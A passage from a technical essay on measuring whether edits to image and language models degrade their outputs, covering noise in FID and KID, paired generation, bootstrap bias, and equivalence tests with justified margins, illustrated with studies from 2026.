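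The Gaussian kernel has the theoretical advantage of being characteristic, which means that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical (Liu and Gandy, 2026, *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*). KID's kernel is not characteristic, since it ignores any difference that leaves the first three moments unchanged. But a characteristic kernel on embeddings still misses changes that the embeddings leave out, and it may need an impractical number of images to detect the others. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a Gaussian kernel applied directly to pixels detects small shifts in simple pictures of digits reasonably well, but would need huge samples to detect a change in the content of natural photographs.

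In a later test on medical images, CMMD ranked two sets of images in the wrong order. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) compared real brain MRI scans with several other sets of images. CMMD rated synthetic chest CT images, which imitate a different type of scan, as closer to the real scans than the output of a weak MRI generator. FID put the two in the expected order.

The embedding seems to be a large part of the problem. When Nishankar and colleagues changed only the network and kept the same scoring rule, CLIP features separated real from generated scans with an AUC of 0.582, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Inception features reached 0.555, and features from a network trained on radiology images reached 0.819. They were testing their own metric on the type of image it was designed for, so the result is weak evidence about how CMMD performs on ordinary photographs.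 They also cite an earlier study in which generator rankings agreed less with expert judgment when the networks were trained on medical images than when they were trained on ImageNet, so training on the right kind of image does not guarantee a better metric.

### Does KID solve the sample-size problem?

Researchers often recommend KID when images are scarce. Seo and colleagues call it robust even with limited sample sizes in their supplement, and Nishankar and colleagues consider it far more reliable than FID for small medical datasets. They are right that the average KID does not depend on the number of images, which makes scores from different sample sizes comparable. But an unbiased estimate can still vary too much to be informative, as the U-statistic from two images per model did.

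In the two-feature example, unbiasedness does little to help detect a change. Suppose an edit creates a true squared distance of 0.005 between the models. The estimate averages 0.005 at every sample size, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the change about 7% of the time with 100 images per model, 27% with 1,000 and more than 99% with 10,000. Rarer damage is harder to detect. Halving the share of ruined outputs divides the squared distance by four, so an evaluator needs four times as many images to detect it as often.

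A KID near zero is good evidence of no degradation only if the sample was large enough to rule out a distance that matters. Liu and Gandy's MMD-based equivalence tests are designed to rule out such a distance.

An experiment by Wei and colleagues shows the same need for large samples, using real photographs. They tested whether an MMD could distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.1, a smaller test set that other researchers made later. They trained a kernel on separate images to make the difference as easy to detect as possible. Even with this kernel, the test found the difference only 71% of the time with 1,031 test images from each collection. The rate rose to 96% with twice as many CIFAR-10 images and to 100% with four times as many, although the larger runs also had more images for training the kernel.

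## Which sources of randomness the error bar must cover

An error bar shows how much a score would typically change if someone repeated the measurement, so its width depends on which steps they repeat. An evaluator could draw new images from the same edited model, choose new prompts, or redo the edit from the beginning.

| Source of randomness | How to redraw it | When it belongs in the error bar |
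|---|---|---|
| Generation noise | Generate new images with new sampling seeds | Always |
| Choice of prompts | Draw new prompts of the same kind | When the claim goes beyond the prompts tested |
| Finite reference set | Draw new photographs | When the photographs stand for a wider population |
| Seed of the intervention | Repeat the edit on the same original model | When the claim is about the method |
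| Seed of the original training run | Retrain the original model, then edit it | When the claim covers other models trained the same way |

For a claim about one released model, the error bar normally needs to cover the first three sources of randomness. The model's weights are fixed, so its users don't need to know how the edit would have turned out with another seed. A claim that a method preserves behaviour is about edits that other developers will make, so it also requires repeated runs of the intervention.

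Generating several images per prompt is no substitute for using more prompts. *ORCA* (2026), a paper on compositional failures in text-to-image models, bootstraps its score on the GenEval benchmark by resampling 2,212 images, four for each of 553 prompts, as if they were all independent. But images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation is 0.5, the standard error for new prompts of the same kind is about 1.6 times the bootstrap estimate. Resampling whole prompts, each with its four images, accounts for this correlation.

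*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* treats the mean and covariance of the real images as fixed, since a proper comparison uses the same real images for every model. That is reasonable if the claim is only about distance from those images. For a wider claim, an evaluator can resample the real images as well as the generated ones, as *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) does, or repeat the comparison with other real images. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) repeated the comparison for image generators trained on ImageNet, and every training run of its new variant beat every run of the old one against both the usual real images and a held-out set.

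### How much retraining changes FID

Published error bars often cover only generation noise because retraining takes a lot of compute. In *ORCA*, each training run took one to two days on four GPUs. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured how much variation between training runs such error bars miss. They trained 25 copies of SiT-B/2, an image generator, on ImageNet with the same recipe but different training seeds. They then generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each copy and computed the FID of every set.

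The 250 scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Within one network, the standard deviation over sampling seeds was 0.14. The standard deviation of the 25 networks' average scores was 0.44, about three times as large. With $J$ networks and $K$ sets of images from each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{gen}}^2}{JK}.$$

The standard error is 0.44 with ten sets of images from one network and 0.15 with one set from each of ten networks, even though the total number of images is the same. Generating more images from a single network does not reduce the variance between networks.

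Dufour and colleagues varied one source of training randomness at a time. Varying only the noise that this type of training adds at every step gave an FID standard deviation of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for the initial weights and 0.22 for the order of the training images. In a control, they retrained the model 24 times with all three fixed, so the runs differed only through tiny rounding differences between GPU computations. The final weights still differed by about 5–6%, but the standard deviation of the average FID was only 0.047. Most of that is probably generation noise left after averaging over the ten sets, which would contribute about 0.04 if the sets were independent.

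Dufour and colleagues also trained four model sizes and tested them at many points during training. The standard deviation between runs was usually 1–2% of the average FID, with a median of 1.3%, and larger models were not consistently more stable. The study covers only one model family and one dataset, so other generators may have a different spread. The effect of retraining relative to resampling also depended on the metric. Retraining moved the score 4.8 times as much as resampling did when the metric used DINOv2 embeddings, but only 0.28 times as much for recall, which measures how many real images have a similar generated one.

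*What Does a Stream Model Buy You in Flow Matching?* (Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern with another type of model on CIFAR-10. An earlier paper had reported that its method improved FID by 0.13, with standard errors of 0.006 to 0.009 from scoring one trained model 20 times. Xu trained the baseline with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.094 between runs, or 2.6% of the average. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.133, so chance alone could easily have produced the reported improvement.

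### Does the 2% rule apply to an edited checkpoint?

Dufour and colleagues advise treating any FID gap below about 2% as inconclusive. This threshold is, if anything, too lenient for comparing two separately trained models. If two SiT-B/2 networks were trained with the same recipe and scored once each, their FIDs would differ by more than 2% in over a quarter of such comparisons. Chance alone would produce a gap larger than about 3.7% only 5% of the time. This is consistent with their advice elsewhere in the paper, where they call for several training seeds before anyone reports a gain below 3–4%.

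The rule is too strict for an edit of one fixed checkpoint. The original and edited models share a training run, so variation between training runs largely cancels in the difference between their scores. If the edited SiT-B/2 model has the same generation noise as the original, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of 0.19. Chance would rarely produce a gap above 0.38, or 1.1% of the FID. A 2% rise in FID would be 3.6 standard deviations, which is strong evidence of real damage, so a developer would be wrong to dismiss it as inconclusive.

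This reasoning applies only to a claim about that checkpoint. The same edit might do more damage to another checkpoint, so a claim about all models trained this way requires editing several of them and measuring how much the change in FID varies between them.

The lottery study doesn't measure how much an edit's own seed matters. Some edits, such as rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value, involve no randomness. Repeated fine-tuning runs of a diffusion model start from the same weights but differ in their training noise and order of examples. Fine-tuning usually takes far fewer steps than the 400,000 used to train the SiT-B/2 models, so its effect on FID probably varies less between seeds. A developer has to repeat the edit with different seeds to find out.

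Two training runs per variant are not enough. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* preregistered a rule for comparing two variants with two runs each. Under this rule, the variants counted as different if the gap between their averages was larger than the gap between the two runs of either variant. The paper calculates that if the variants were equally good, one would still be judged better 21.6% of the time.

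### Generating from the same prompts and noise

An evaluator can often reduce the noise in a comparison by giving both models the same prompts and the same initial noise, which is called paired generation. Let $F_P$ and $F_Q$ be the original and edited models' scores. The variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(F_Q-F_P)=\mathrm{Var}(F_Q)+\mathrm{Var}(F_P)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(F_Q,F_P).$$

If both scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Pairing therefore reduces the variance when the correlation is positive, has no effect when it is zero, and increases the variance when it is negative. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance as much as generating ten times as many images. The same formula applies when two language models answer the same benchmark questions, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025)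 points out.

The benefit of pairing seeds varies a lot. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared two tax policies in a simulated economy and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 over 22 shared seeds. In one comparison, the paired 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired interval was −0.097 to 0.018. In a toy experiment by Xu, the reported standard deviations imply a correlation of only about 0.25, which reduces the standard error by 13%.

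For images, the correlation depends on whether the two models turn the same noise into similar pictures. In *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this on four large text-to-image models. They split the initial noise into a coarse part, made of averages over small blocks, and a fine part. Redrawing the fine part left the composition largely intact, but redrawing the coarse part produced an unrelated composition. The composition became fixed very early in sampling.

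An edit that barely affects these early steps should therefore leave most pictures similar, so pairing should work well. Pairing may help much less when an intervention disrupts those steps. Duan and colleagues found that reducing the number of sampling steps from 50 to 4 changed people's identities and the layout of the picture, even from the same noise. Some watermarks alter the initial noise itself, so the two models can share only the prompts.

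To measure the benefit of pairing, an evaluator can generate several paired sets, compute the change in FID for each, and take the standard deviation of those changes. Conditions other than the noise should match too. In *Rethinking Prediction Horizons* (2026), the paired runs share the noise, class labels, checkpoint, number of images and evaluation environment.

Pairing runs by seed helps only if the analysis accounts for it. Xu trained the baseline and a corrected version of the audited method with the same five seeds. A paired test supported the conclusion, at the 5% level, that the two differed by less than 0.13 FID, but a test that treated the same runs as independent did not.

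### Three ways to get a standard error for FID

The most direct method is to generate several independent sets of images and take the standard deviation of their scores. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* used 50 sets for each of five GANs. With 50,000 images per set, the standard deviations were between 0.041 and 0.058. A standard deviation estimated from fewer sets is less precise, typically off by about a quarter with ten sets and by half with three.

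In the Forget-It-All table, two FIDs of about 14 differed by only 0.02. The GAN with the standard deviation of 0.058 had a similar FID of 14.6. If Stable Diffusion is about as noisy, two independent sets of 50,000 images from one unchanged model would have FIDs within 0.02 of each other only about 19% of the time, and two sets of 10,000 only about 9%. The close agreement may therefore be partly luck, unless the two models shared prompts and seeds. The half-point improvement after erasure with FMN is probably too large to be generation noise alone.

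The second method, subsampling, needs only one set of images. An evaluator can split 50,000 images into five blocks of 10,000, compute the FID of each block, and divide the standard deviation of the five scores by $\sqrt5$. This estimates the standard error of the score from all 50,000 images, because the variance of FID falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ when the true distance is well above zero. The evaluator should centre the error bar on the score from all the images, because the scores of the smaller blocks are more biased. Scores from overlapping subsets vary too little and need a correction like the one for KID's subsets.

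The third method uses a formula. Rippl, Munk and Sturm (2015), in *Limit laws of the empirical Wasserstein distance*, proved that for Gaussian data the plug-in estimate is approximately normal in large samples if the two distributions differ, and they derived its variance. With a single feature and a known reference distribution, their result gives

$$\text{standard error}\approx s\,\sqrt{\frac{4(m-m_w)^2+2(s-s_w)^2}{n}}.$$

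In the example from the first section, the means were 3 and 1, the standard deviations 2 and 1, and the FID 5. With 10,000 generated images, the standard error of the FID is 0.085. This error grows with the distance between the distributions, which may be one reason FID is noisier for worse models.

When the distributions are identical, the formula gives zero. As with KID, the error then shrinks as $1/n$ and isn't normally distributed. The theory also assumes a fixed number of features and a very large sample, so with 2,048 features the normal approximation may be poor. None of the three methods accounts for the bias in FID.

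### Why the ordinary bootstrap shifts the score

The bootstrap also needs only one set of images. It repeatedly draws $n$ images from the $n$ available, with replacement, and recomputes the score each time. For FID, the resulting scores are too high.

The earlier single-feature example shows why. The square of the sample mean $m$ is too high by $1/n$ on average. A bootstrap resample has its own mean, which differs from $m$ by a random amount with a variance of about $1/n$. Its square is therefore too high by about $2/n$ on average, so the bootstrap in effect adds the plug-in bias a second time. The extra error comes from duplicates, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images and counts many of them more than once.

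*Bernoulli Flow Models* (2026) reports bootstrap results for an image generator on three collections, using 50,000 generated images for each.

| Collection | FID from all images | Bootstrap mean | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 5.86 | 6.14 | 6.03 to 6.22 |
| Churches | 5.32 | 5.59 | 5.50 to 5.67 |
| Faces | 10.87 | 11.21 | 11.11 to 11.36 |

Every interval lies entirely above the score whose uncertainty it should show. The paper attributes this upward shift to duplicates. The shift affects comparisons between two models much less, because it is similar for both. On bedrooms, the gap between this generator and an older one was 0.35 with all the images and averaged 0.34 over the resamples.

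A simple remedy is to use only the standard deviation of the bootstrap scores, which is what *ORCA* reports. For bedrooms it is 0.04, so the interval is 5.86 ± 0.08. Another remedy is to reflect the bootstrap interval around the original score, which gives 5.50 to 5.69. This also removes most of the plug-in bias, because the bootstrap shift estimates that bias. For a paired comparison, the evaluator can resample prompts, keep both models' images for each prompt together, and compute the interval for the change in FID.

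*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* tries to match the bias of a 10,000-image score with resamples of 15,823 images, about 10,000 of them distinct. This only partly works, because the duplicates still add noise to the mean and covariance. By the argument above, the bias is close to that of a score from 7,900 images. Matching the bias of a 10,000-image score would take about 20,000 images.

The bootstrap has a more serious problem when an evaluator computes FID directly between the original and edited models and the edit has changed almost nothing. In the single-feature example, the spread of the bootstrap scores then depends heavily on how far $m$ was from 0 in that sample. Rippl and colleagues proved that resampling works in this case if each resample is much smaller than the full sample. The resample's own error is then so much larger than the original error in $m$ that the original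 error hardly matters.

### Comparing the original model with itself

An evaluator can avoid these difficulties by measuring how far the original model appears to be from itself. The procedure is:

1. Generate one set of images from the original model on the test prompts.
2. Generate 19 more sets from the original model, with the same prompts and fresh sampling seeds, and compute the distance of each from the first set.
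3. Generate one set from the edited model in the same way, and compute its distance from the first set.

If the edit changed nothing, the edited model's set is a twentieth draw from the same distribution as the other 19, and it would have the largest of the 20 distances one time in 20. If it does have the largest distance, the evaluator can therefore report a change at the 5% level. This test works for any metric and needs no formula for the standard error. It also allows for bias, because all 20 distances use the same number of images.

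The edited model also needs a fresh seed. Shared seeds reduce noise when the evaluator compares two models' distances from photographs, but they make the direct distance between the models too small, as in the KID example.

Comparing the original model with itself is also useful for individual prompts. For example, after SPM erased the *Great Wave*, the similarity for *Red Fuji* was 0.77. That number would be easier to interpret next to the similarity between two pictures of *Red Fuji* that the original model generated from different seeds.

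The evaluator should run the self-comparison with the same software, captions and photographs as the main test. The two published FID scores for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 10,000 captions differ by 1.17. If the model is about as noisy as the GAN with an FID of 14.6, that gap is roughly six times what generation noise would typically produce, so the papers' procedures probably differed. Dufour and colleagues cite earlier work in which JPEG compression and the choice of resizing method shifted FID by as much as the improvements that papers report.

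## From "no significant difference" to a test of equivalence

Once an evaluator has a standard error, they can test whether a score changed. Many reports of preserved behaviour rest on such a test and on the following argument:

1. The evaluator tested for a difference between the original and edited models.
2. The p-value was above 0.05, so a gap this large would not be unusual if the edit had done nothing.
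3. Therefore the edit changed nothing.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a small or noisy evaluation tends to give a large p-value whether or not the edit did harm. The argument also needs the premise that the test would probably have detected a change large enough to matter. In the earlier example with 100 items per model, the chance of detecting a 5-point drop was only 14%, so this premise was false.

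Even with the extra premise, the conclusion is too strong. A test has high power only against changes above a certain size, so at best the evaluator can conclude that the edit probably caused no change that large. The evidence for this may also be weaker than it seems. Researchers often aim for 80% power. A non-significant result then has a 95% chance if nothing changed and a 20% chance if the change was as large as the one they planned for, so it is 4.75 times as likely under no change. When the power is 14%, it is only 1.1 times as likely.

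The medical statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland made this point in the title of a short 1995 BMJ note, *Absence of Evidence Is Not Evidence of Absence*. When trials of short counselling sessions for drinkers found no significant benefit, researchers could not tell whether the counselling had failed or the trials were inconclusive. According to *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions*, this confusion held back both the science and its use. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, published in PNAS, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) count treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect among the most widespread misinterpretations in science, and they recommend equivalence testing as the remedy.

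### Power computed from the observed result

An evaluator might try to supply the missing premise by calculating the test's power from the data, treating the observed change as the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call the use of such calculations to interpret a finished experiment "fundamentally flawed". One problem is that this "observed power" contains no information beyond the p-value. If $z$ is the observed change divided by its standard error, then for an approximately normal estimate

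$$\text{observed power}\approx\Phi(|z|-1.96)+\Phi(-|z|-1.96),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to $z=1.96$ and an observed power of 50%, so every non-significant result has an observed power below 50%. If the two models' scores are identical, the observed power is 5%, the lowest possible value. An evaluator who required high observed power before accepting "no change" would therefore never accept it, and would be furthest from accepting it when the scores agreed perfectly.

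The University of Texas' *Common Misteaks*, a guide to statistical errors, adds that calculating power for the observed effect "misses the whole point of considering practical significance". The size of a change that matters must be chosen independently of the observed result. *Guidelines for effective sample size determination* (Lenth, 2001) gives an example of the proper use of power. The planners of a blood-pressure trial want an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 15 mm Hg, and expect a standard deviation of 20 mm Hg based on similar experiments.

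Calculating power after the experiment is legitimate if the effect size comes from outside the data. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) cites earlier warnings that criticisms of observed power do not apply to every power analysis done after data collection. But a confidence interval is usually more informative. *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey* (2024), a commentary on Hoenig and Heisey's article, accepts the smallest detectable effect as a decent rough guide to the uncertainty of a non-significant result but prefers the confidence interval, which has a known probability of containing the true value.

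### Two one-sided tests

Let $\theta$ be the true change in a score and $\Delta$ the equivalence margin. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that $\theta\le-\Delta$ or $\theta\ge\Delta$. The standard method is called two one-sided tests (TOST). Donald Schuirmann described it in 1987 for deciding whether two formulations of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent, and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, wrote a practical introduction. With an estimated change $\hat\theta$ and standard error $\mathrm{SE}$, the evaluator computes

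$$t_L=\frac{\hat\theta+\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}},\qquad t_U=\frac{\hat\theta-\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

In large samples, $t_L$ above 1.645 rules out a fall of $\Delta$ or more, and $t_U$ below −1.645 rules out a rise of $\Delta$ or more, each at the 5% level. The evaluator can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. Many papers therefore report only the larger of the two p-values, as *Assessment of Diagnostic Competences With Standardized Patients Versus Virtual Patients* does.

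A confidence interval gives the same decision. The condition on $t_L$ is equivalent to $\hat\theta-1.645\,\mathrm{SE}>-\Delta$, and the condition on $t_U$ to $\hat\theta+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}<\Delta$. Both hold when the whole 90% interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end. Running two tests does not raise the overall error rate above 5%, because the true change cannot be both a large rise and a large fall.

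TOST is not the only equivalence test. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* notes that there is little consensus on the best method, and that a version of TOST for correlations fails to keep its stated error rate in small samples. Any version needs a reliable standard error.

A non-inferiority test uses only one of the two tests. For FID, the evaluator needs only to rule out a rise of $\Delta$ or more. For accuracy, only a fall matters. This can support a claim that quality did not get worse, but not a claim that behaviour stayed the same, because a score can improve even when the model has been damaged, as when erasing art styles with ESD improved FID.

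In *PRISM*, for example, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) changed the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B to reduce harmful tool use. In one setting, the share of responses that proposed a harmful action fell from 69.5% to 42.8%. On 914 ordinary tool-use tasks, the intervention made 35 correct answers wrong and 12 wrong answers correct, a net loss of 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of this loss is about 0.75 points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is 3.7 points. The intervention therefore passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points, even though the loss is highly statistically significant.

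Bonás and colleagues had used the same 5-point limit on 86 other tasks to choose the strength of the intervention. But they compared the observed drop with the limit without allowing for sampling error, so a setting could pass by chance. They acknowledge that passing this check does not establish non-inferiority.

### A rise of 0.2 in FID

Suppose an edit raises the measured FID by 0.2, and the standard deviation between sets of images from the same model is 0.137, as Dufour and colleagues found for generation noise. The standard error of the change is $0.137\sqrt2=0.194$ with one set per model and $0.194/\sqrt5=0.087$ with five. The table shows what an evaluator could conclude with margins of 0.3 and 0.6.

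| Sets per model | 90% interval for the change | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.3? | Equivalent within 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.12 to 0.52 | No (p = 0.30) | Not shown | Yes |
| 5 | 0.06 to 0.34 | Yes (p = 0.02) | Not shown | Yes |

A change can be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalent, as with five sets and a margin of 0.6. With one set and a margin of 0.3, the change is not significant, but equivalence remains unproven because the change may be harmless or may be a rise of as much as 0.5.

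With one set per model, the evaluator could not have shown equivalence within 0.3 even if the two scores were identical, because the 90% interval extends 0.32 to either side of the estimate. Four sets per model would give an 85% chance of showing equivalence if the edit changed nothing. If the true rise is 0.2, the evaluator would need 24 sets per model for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 0.3, because 0.2 is so close to the margin.

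Schuirmann compared TOST with an older method called the power approach, in which a researcher accepts equivalence if the change is not significant and the test had at least 80% power to detect a change as large as the margin. This method can reject equivalence when the data are better, even though it supplies the premise missing from the original argument. With a margin of 0.6 and one set per model, the power is 87% and the change is not significant, so the evaluator accepts equivalence. With five sets, the change is significant, so the evaluator must withdraw the claim, even though the interval is narrower and lies further inside the margin.

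The calculation treats the standard deviation as known. If the evaluator estimated it from five sets per model and got the same value, the interval would widen slightly, to between 0.04 and 0.36, and the conclusions would be the same. The interval accounts only for generation noise and assumes that the two models' FIDs have the same bias.

### What can justify a margin

The best justification for a margin is usually the harm that a change would do to users. If a model handles a million requests a day, a 1-percentage-point fall in its success rate means 10,000 more failures a day, and a developer can decide whether that is tolerable. It is much harder to say what a change in FID means for users. In the study by Komaei Koma and colleagues, the edit called ADV raised FID by only 0.61 but cut the model's composition score by more than a third. Even an FID margin as small as 0.6 therefore gives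 no assurance that the model still draws what users ask for.

A developer can also set the margin by weighing the loss against the benefit of the intervention. A loss of up to 5 points on ordinary tasks may be acceptable in exchange for a large reduction in harmful actions, but not for a slightly smaller model file. A margin chosen this way supports a claim that the loss is acceptable, not a claim of no degradation. A developer who makes the first claim should report the loss.

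When nobody knows what a unit of the metric means to users, the evaluator can compare the change with a known degradation. For example, they could blur the original model's images until people begin to notice, measure how much FID rises, and set the margin well below that rise. Because FID is more sensitive to some kinds of damage than others, this margin is reliable only for damage similar to blurring.

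Clinical trials offer precedents for both kinds of test. A generic drug usually counts as bioequivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its average absorption to the original drug's lies between 80% and 125%. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers often require the new drug to keep at least half of the established drug's advantage over a placebo. These conventions are partly arbitrary, but regulators apply the same rules to every company, and a company cannot loosen them after seeing its results.

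### Margins in three papers from 2026

In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models solve the same kinds of puzzle equally well in English and Korean. They had adjusted the difficulty of the puzzles until a reference model scored 75%, 50% or 25%, with a tolerance of 10 points, and they fixed the equivalence margin in advance at 10 points to match this tolerance. Across the 12 models compared, English accuracy minus Korean accuracy ranged from −2.7 to 5.0 points, and all 12 passed the equivalence test.

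The 10-point margin suits the narrow claim that translation did not shift the puzzles' difficulty by more than the benchmark's own tolerance, but it would be far too wide for a claim of no degradation. Llama-4-Maverick solved 20.6% of the puzzles in English, so it could have lost almost half of its correct answers in Korean and still been within 10 points. With a 5-point margin, at least two of the models would have failed the equivalence test. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that equivalence within 10 points does not imply equal accuracy.

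Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, show how much the result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin. They trained small language models in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, and compared five routing designs in pairs by their loss, the model's average error in predicting text. Five of the ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03, although six of the ten also differed significantly. For the pair that differed most, the 90% interval ended at 0.030 after rounding, right at the larger margin.

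One of Ternovtsii and Bilak's two reasons for choosing 0.03 as the main margin is that a standard router, which has more parameters, had a loss 0.033 lower than the best of the five designs. This comparison has a known difference, but it gives weak support, because they treat 0.033 as a real advantage and it is hard to see why 0.030 should then be negligible. If they had followed the usual practice in clinical trials of allowing half of the reference effect, the margin would have been about 0.017, and at most five pairs could have passed. To their credit, they report the results for several margins, so readers can apply a stricter one.

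Ternovtsii and Bilak computed their intervals by resampling 50 batches of test text, so the intervals also reflect only the choice of text. A claim about routing designs needs to account for variation between training runs as well. They trained each design three times, so the published scores allow a rough check. For the two designs that differed most, a 90% interval for the difference in perplexity (the exponential of the loss), based on three runs of each, is about 0 to 0.85. This is within their main margin of about 1, so the claim still holds, but only narrowly.

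*PRISM* uses an equivalence margin chosen after the results were known. Bonás and colleagues compared two versions of their intervention, one constructed from the model's own responses and one from those of a quantized copy. All the intervals for the difference included zero, and they correctly wrote that this established neither superiority nor equivalence. A reviewer then suggested a margin of 7 points. The five relevant comparisons passed, but they labelled the analysis exploratory because they had already seen the outcomes.

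The label matters because anyone who has seen the intervals knows which margins the results will meet. All five estimated differences were below 2 points, but one interval extended to −7.01 in the main analysis, which used a stricter correction (for 18 comparisons). With that correction, the comparison would have missed the 7-point margin by 0.01 points.

### Why noise alone does not justify a margin

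Ternovtsii and Bilak's other reason for 0.03 is that retraining one of their designs with a different seed changed its loss by 0.013. This doesn't justify the margin, though evaluators often find such arguments attractive because a change no larger than the noise seems unimportant. A margin is a judgement about how much change matters, and measurement noise affects only how many samples it takes to detect a change.

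Suppose an evaluator sets the margin for FID at twice the standard deviation between sets of images. With 50,000 images per set, the margin is 0.27. With 10,000 images, the standard deviation would be about $\sqrt5$ times as large, so the margin would be 0.61. By generating fewer images, the evaluator would more than double the damage that counts as no change. (Some equivalence tests for whole distributions derive their margins from a test's power, which needs the same scrutiny.)

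A common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation, has a similar weakness. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, had 11 people rate how well two language models adjusted recordings on request. Their small model scored 0.115 points higher than GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale, with a p-value of 0.095. They recognized that the nonsignificant result did not prove equivalence and ran TOST with a margin of 0.25. The 90% confidence interval for the difference, from 0.002 to 0.229, was within that margin.

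They defend the margin of 0.25 by noting that half a standard deviation of the ratings would have allowed 0.44. But the standard deviation is larger when listeners disagree more, and their disagreement is no reason to tolerate worse sound. It would be more convincing to show that people don't notice or care about a difference of 0.25.

Variation between training runs is a better basis for the margin than measurement noise, because it reflects real differences between models. If a developer would have been happy to release any of several runs, a change smaller than the typical gap between them may well be tolerable. But an edit can push every model in the same harmful direction, and several edits, each within the margin, can add up to a large loss. A developer who makes repeated edits should therefore also compare the latest model with the original.

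### Fixing the margin in advance

Preregistration means recording the analysis plan before collecting data. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, a psychology study, preregistered a margin of 0.15 for a correlation and calculated the necessary sample size from it. A developer could do the same for an edit by recording the metric, the number of images or test items, the margin and the method for computing the interval. For benchmarks, the number of items needed also depends on how often the two models disagree.

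Preregistration prevents an evaluator from adjusting the margin to fit the result, but does not make the margin meaningful. *Validation of the Italian version of the In-Person Telephone Interview*, a study of a test for cognitive impairment, planned its sample size with a margin of 0.5 on a standardized scale, the default when there is no specific hypothesis about the smallest meaningful effect. Lakens mentions conventional values for small, medium and large correlations (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) that researchers can also use to set bounds. Such defaults are better than a margin chosen after seeing the result, but they don't establish whether a particular loss would matter to users.

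### Claims about several metrics

A claim that an edit preserved a model's behaviour usually covers several metrics, such as FID, CLIP score and composition. To support it, the evaluator must show equivalence on each one. Showing equivalence on their average is not enough, because a gain on one metric can offset a loss on another.

A paper can support the claim that no metric has changed by more than its margin by testing each metric at the 5% level, with no correction for the number of tests. If the claim is false, at least one metric is outside its margin and has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all of them pass is also at most 5%. Drug regulators use the same logic when they require a generic drug to match the original in both total and peak absorption.

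Requiring every equivalence test to succeed reduces power. If the edit is harmless and the tests are independent with 80% power each, the chance that all of them succeed falls quickly as the number of metrics grows.

| Metrics | Chance that all pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

To have an 80% chance of passing all five tests, the evaluator needs about 96% power for each, which takes about 57% more samples than 80% power does. Metrics computed from the same outputs are often positively correlated, which reduces the loss of power.

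An evaluator who reports whichever metrics pass is making several separate claims and needs to correct for multiple testing. Bonás and colleagues tested each of their five comparisons at the 1% level for this reason, and Choi and colleagues also corrected for testing 12 models. Without a correction, an evaluator with 20 metrics that had all changed by exactly their margins could expect about one to pass by chance.

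A claim of equal quality should not rest on a single metric. Ternovtsii and Bilak found all ten pairs of designs equivalent in loss, but when they compared three of the designs on three benchmarks, only one of nine comparisons was equivalent within 2 percentage points. The design with the lowest loss was significantly worse than the other two on two of the benchmarks. These small models performed close to chance, so the benchmark results are weak evidence of a real difference in ability, but they still leave a broader claim of equal quality unproven.

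### Are margins arbitrary?

A developer can make almost any edit pass an equivalence test by choosing a wide enough margin, but a significance test does not avoid this problem. An evaluator who treats every non-significant change as no change is in effect using a margin of 1.96 standard errors for the observed change. In the FID example, that margin is 0.38 with one set of images per model and 0.17 with five. It is not based on how large a change matters to users, and it is wider when the evaluator uses fewer sets of images.

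Reporting the interval makes the choice of margin less important, because readers who disagree with the developer's margin can apply their own. Whatever margin the developer chose, the smallest one that the result could support is the end of the 90% interval further from zero, which is 0.52 with one set per model and 0.34 with five.

Some disagreement over the margin will remain, because a medical user and a hobbyist may reasonably tolerate different losses. If the margin is explicit, they can argue about the size of loss that matters to them. A claim of "no significant difference" doesn't give that size, and a reader who doesn't know the standard error can't work it out.

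## Equivalence tests for whole distributions

The equivalence tests so far concern the change in a single score, which can be zero even when an edit has changed every image. An evaluator who wants to claim that the outputs as a whole are nearly the same can instead test the distance between the two models. With $P$ and $Q$ again standing for the original and edited models' output distributions, and $\theta$ now for the equivalence margin, the hypotheses are

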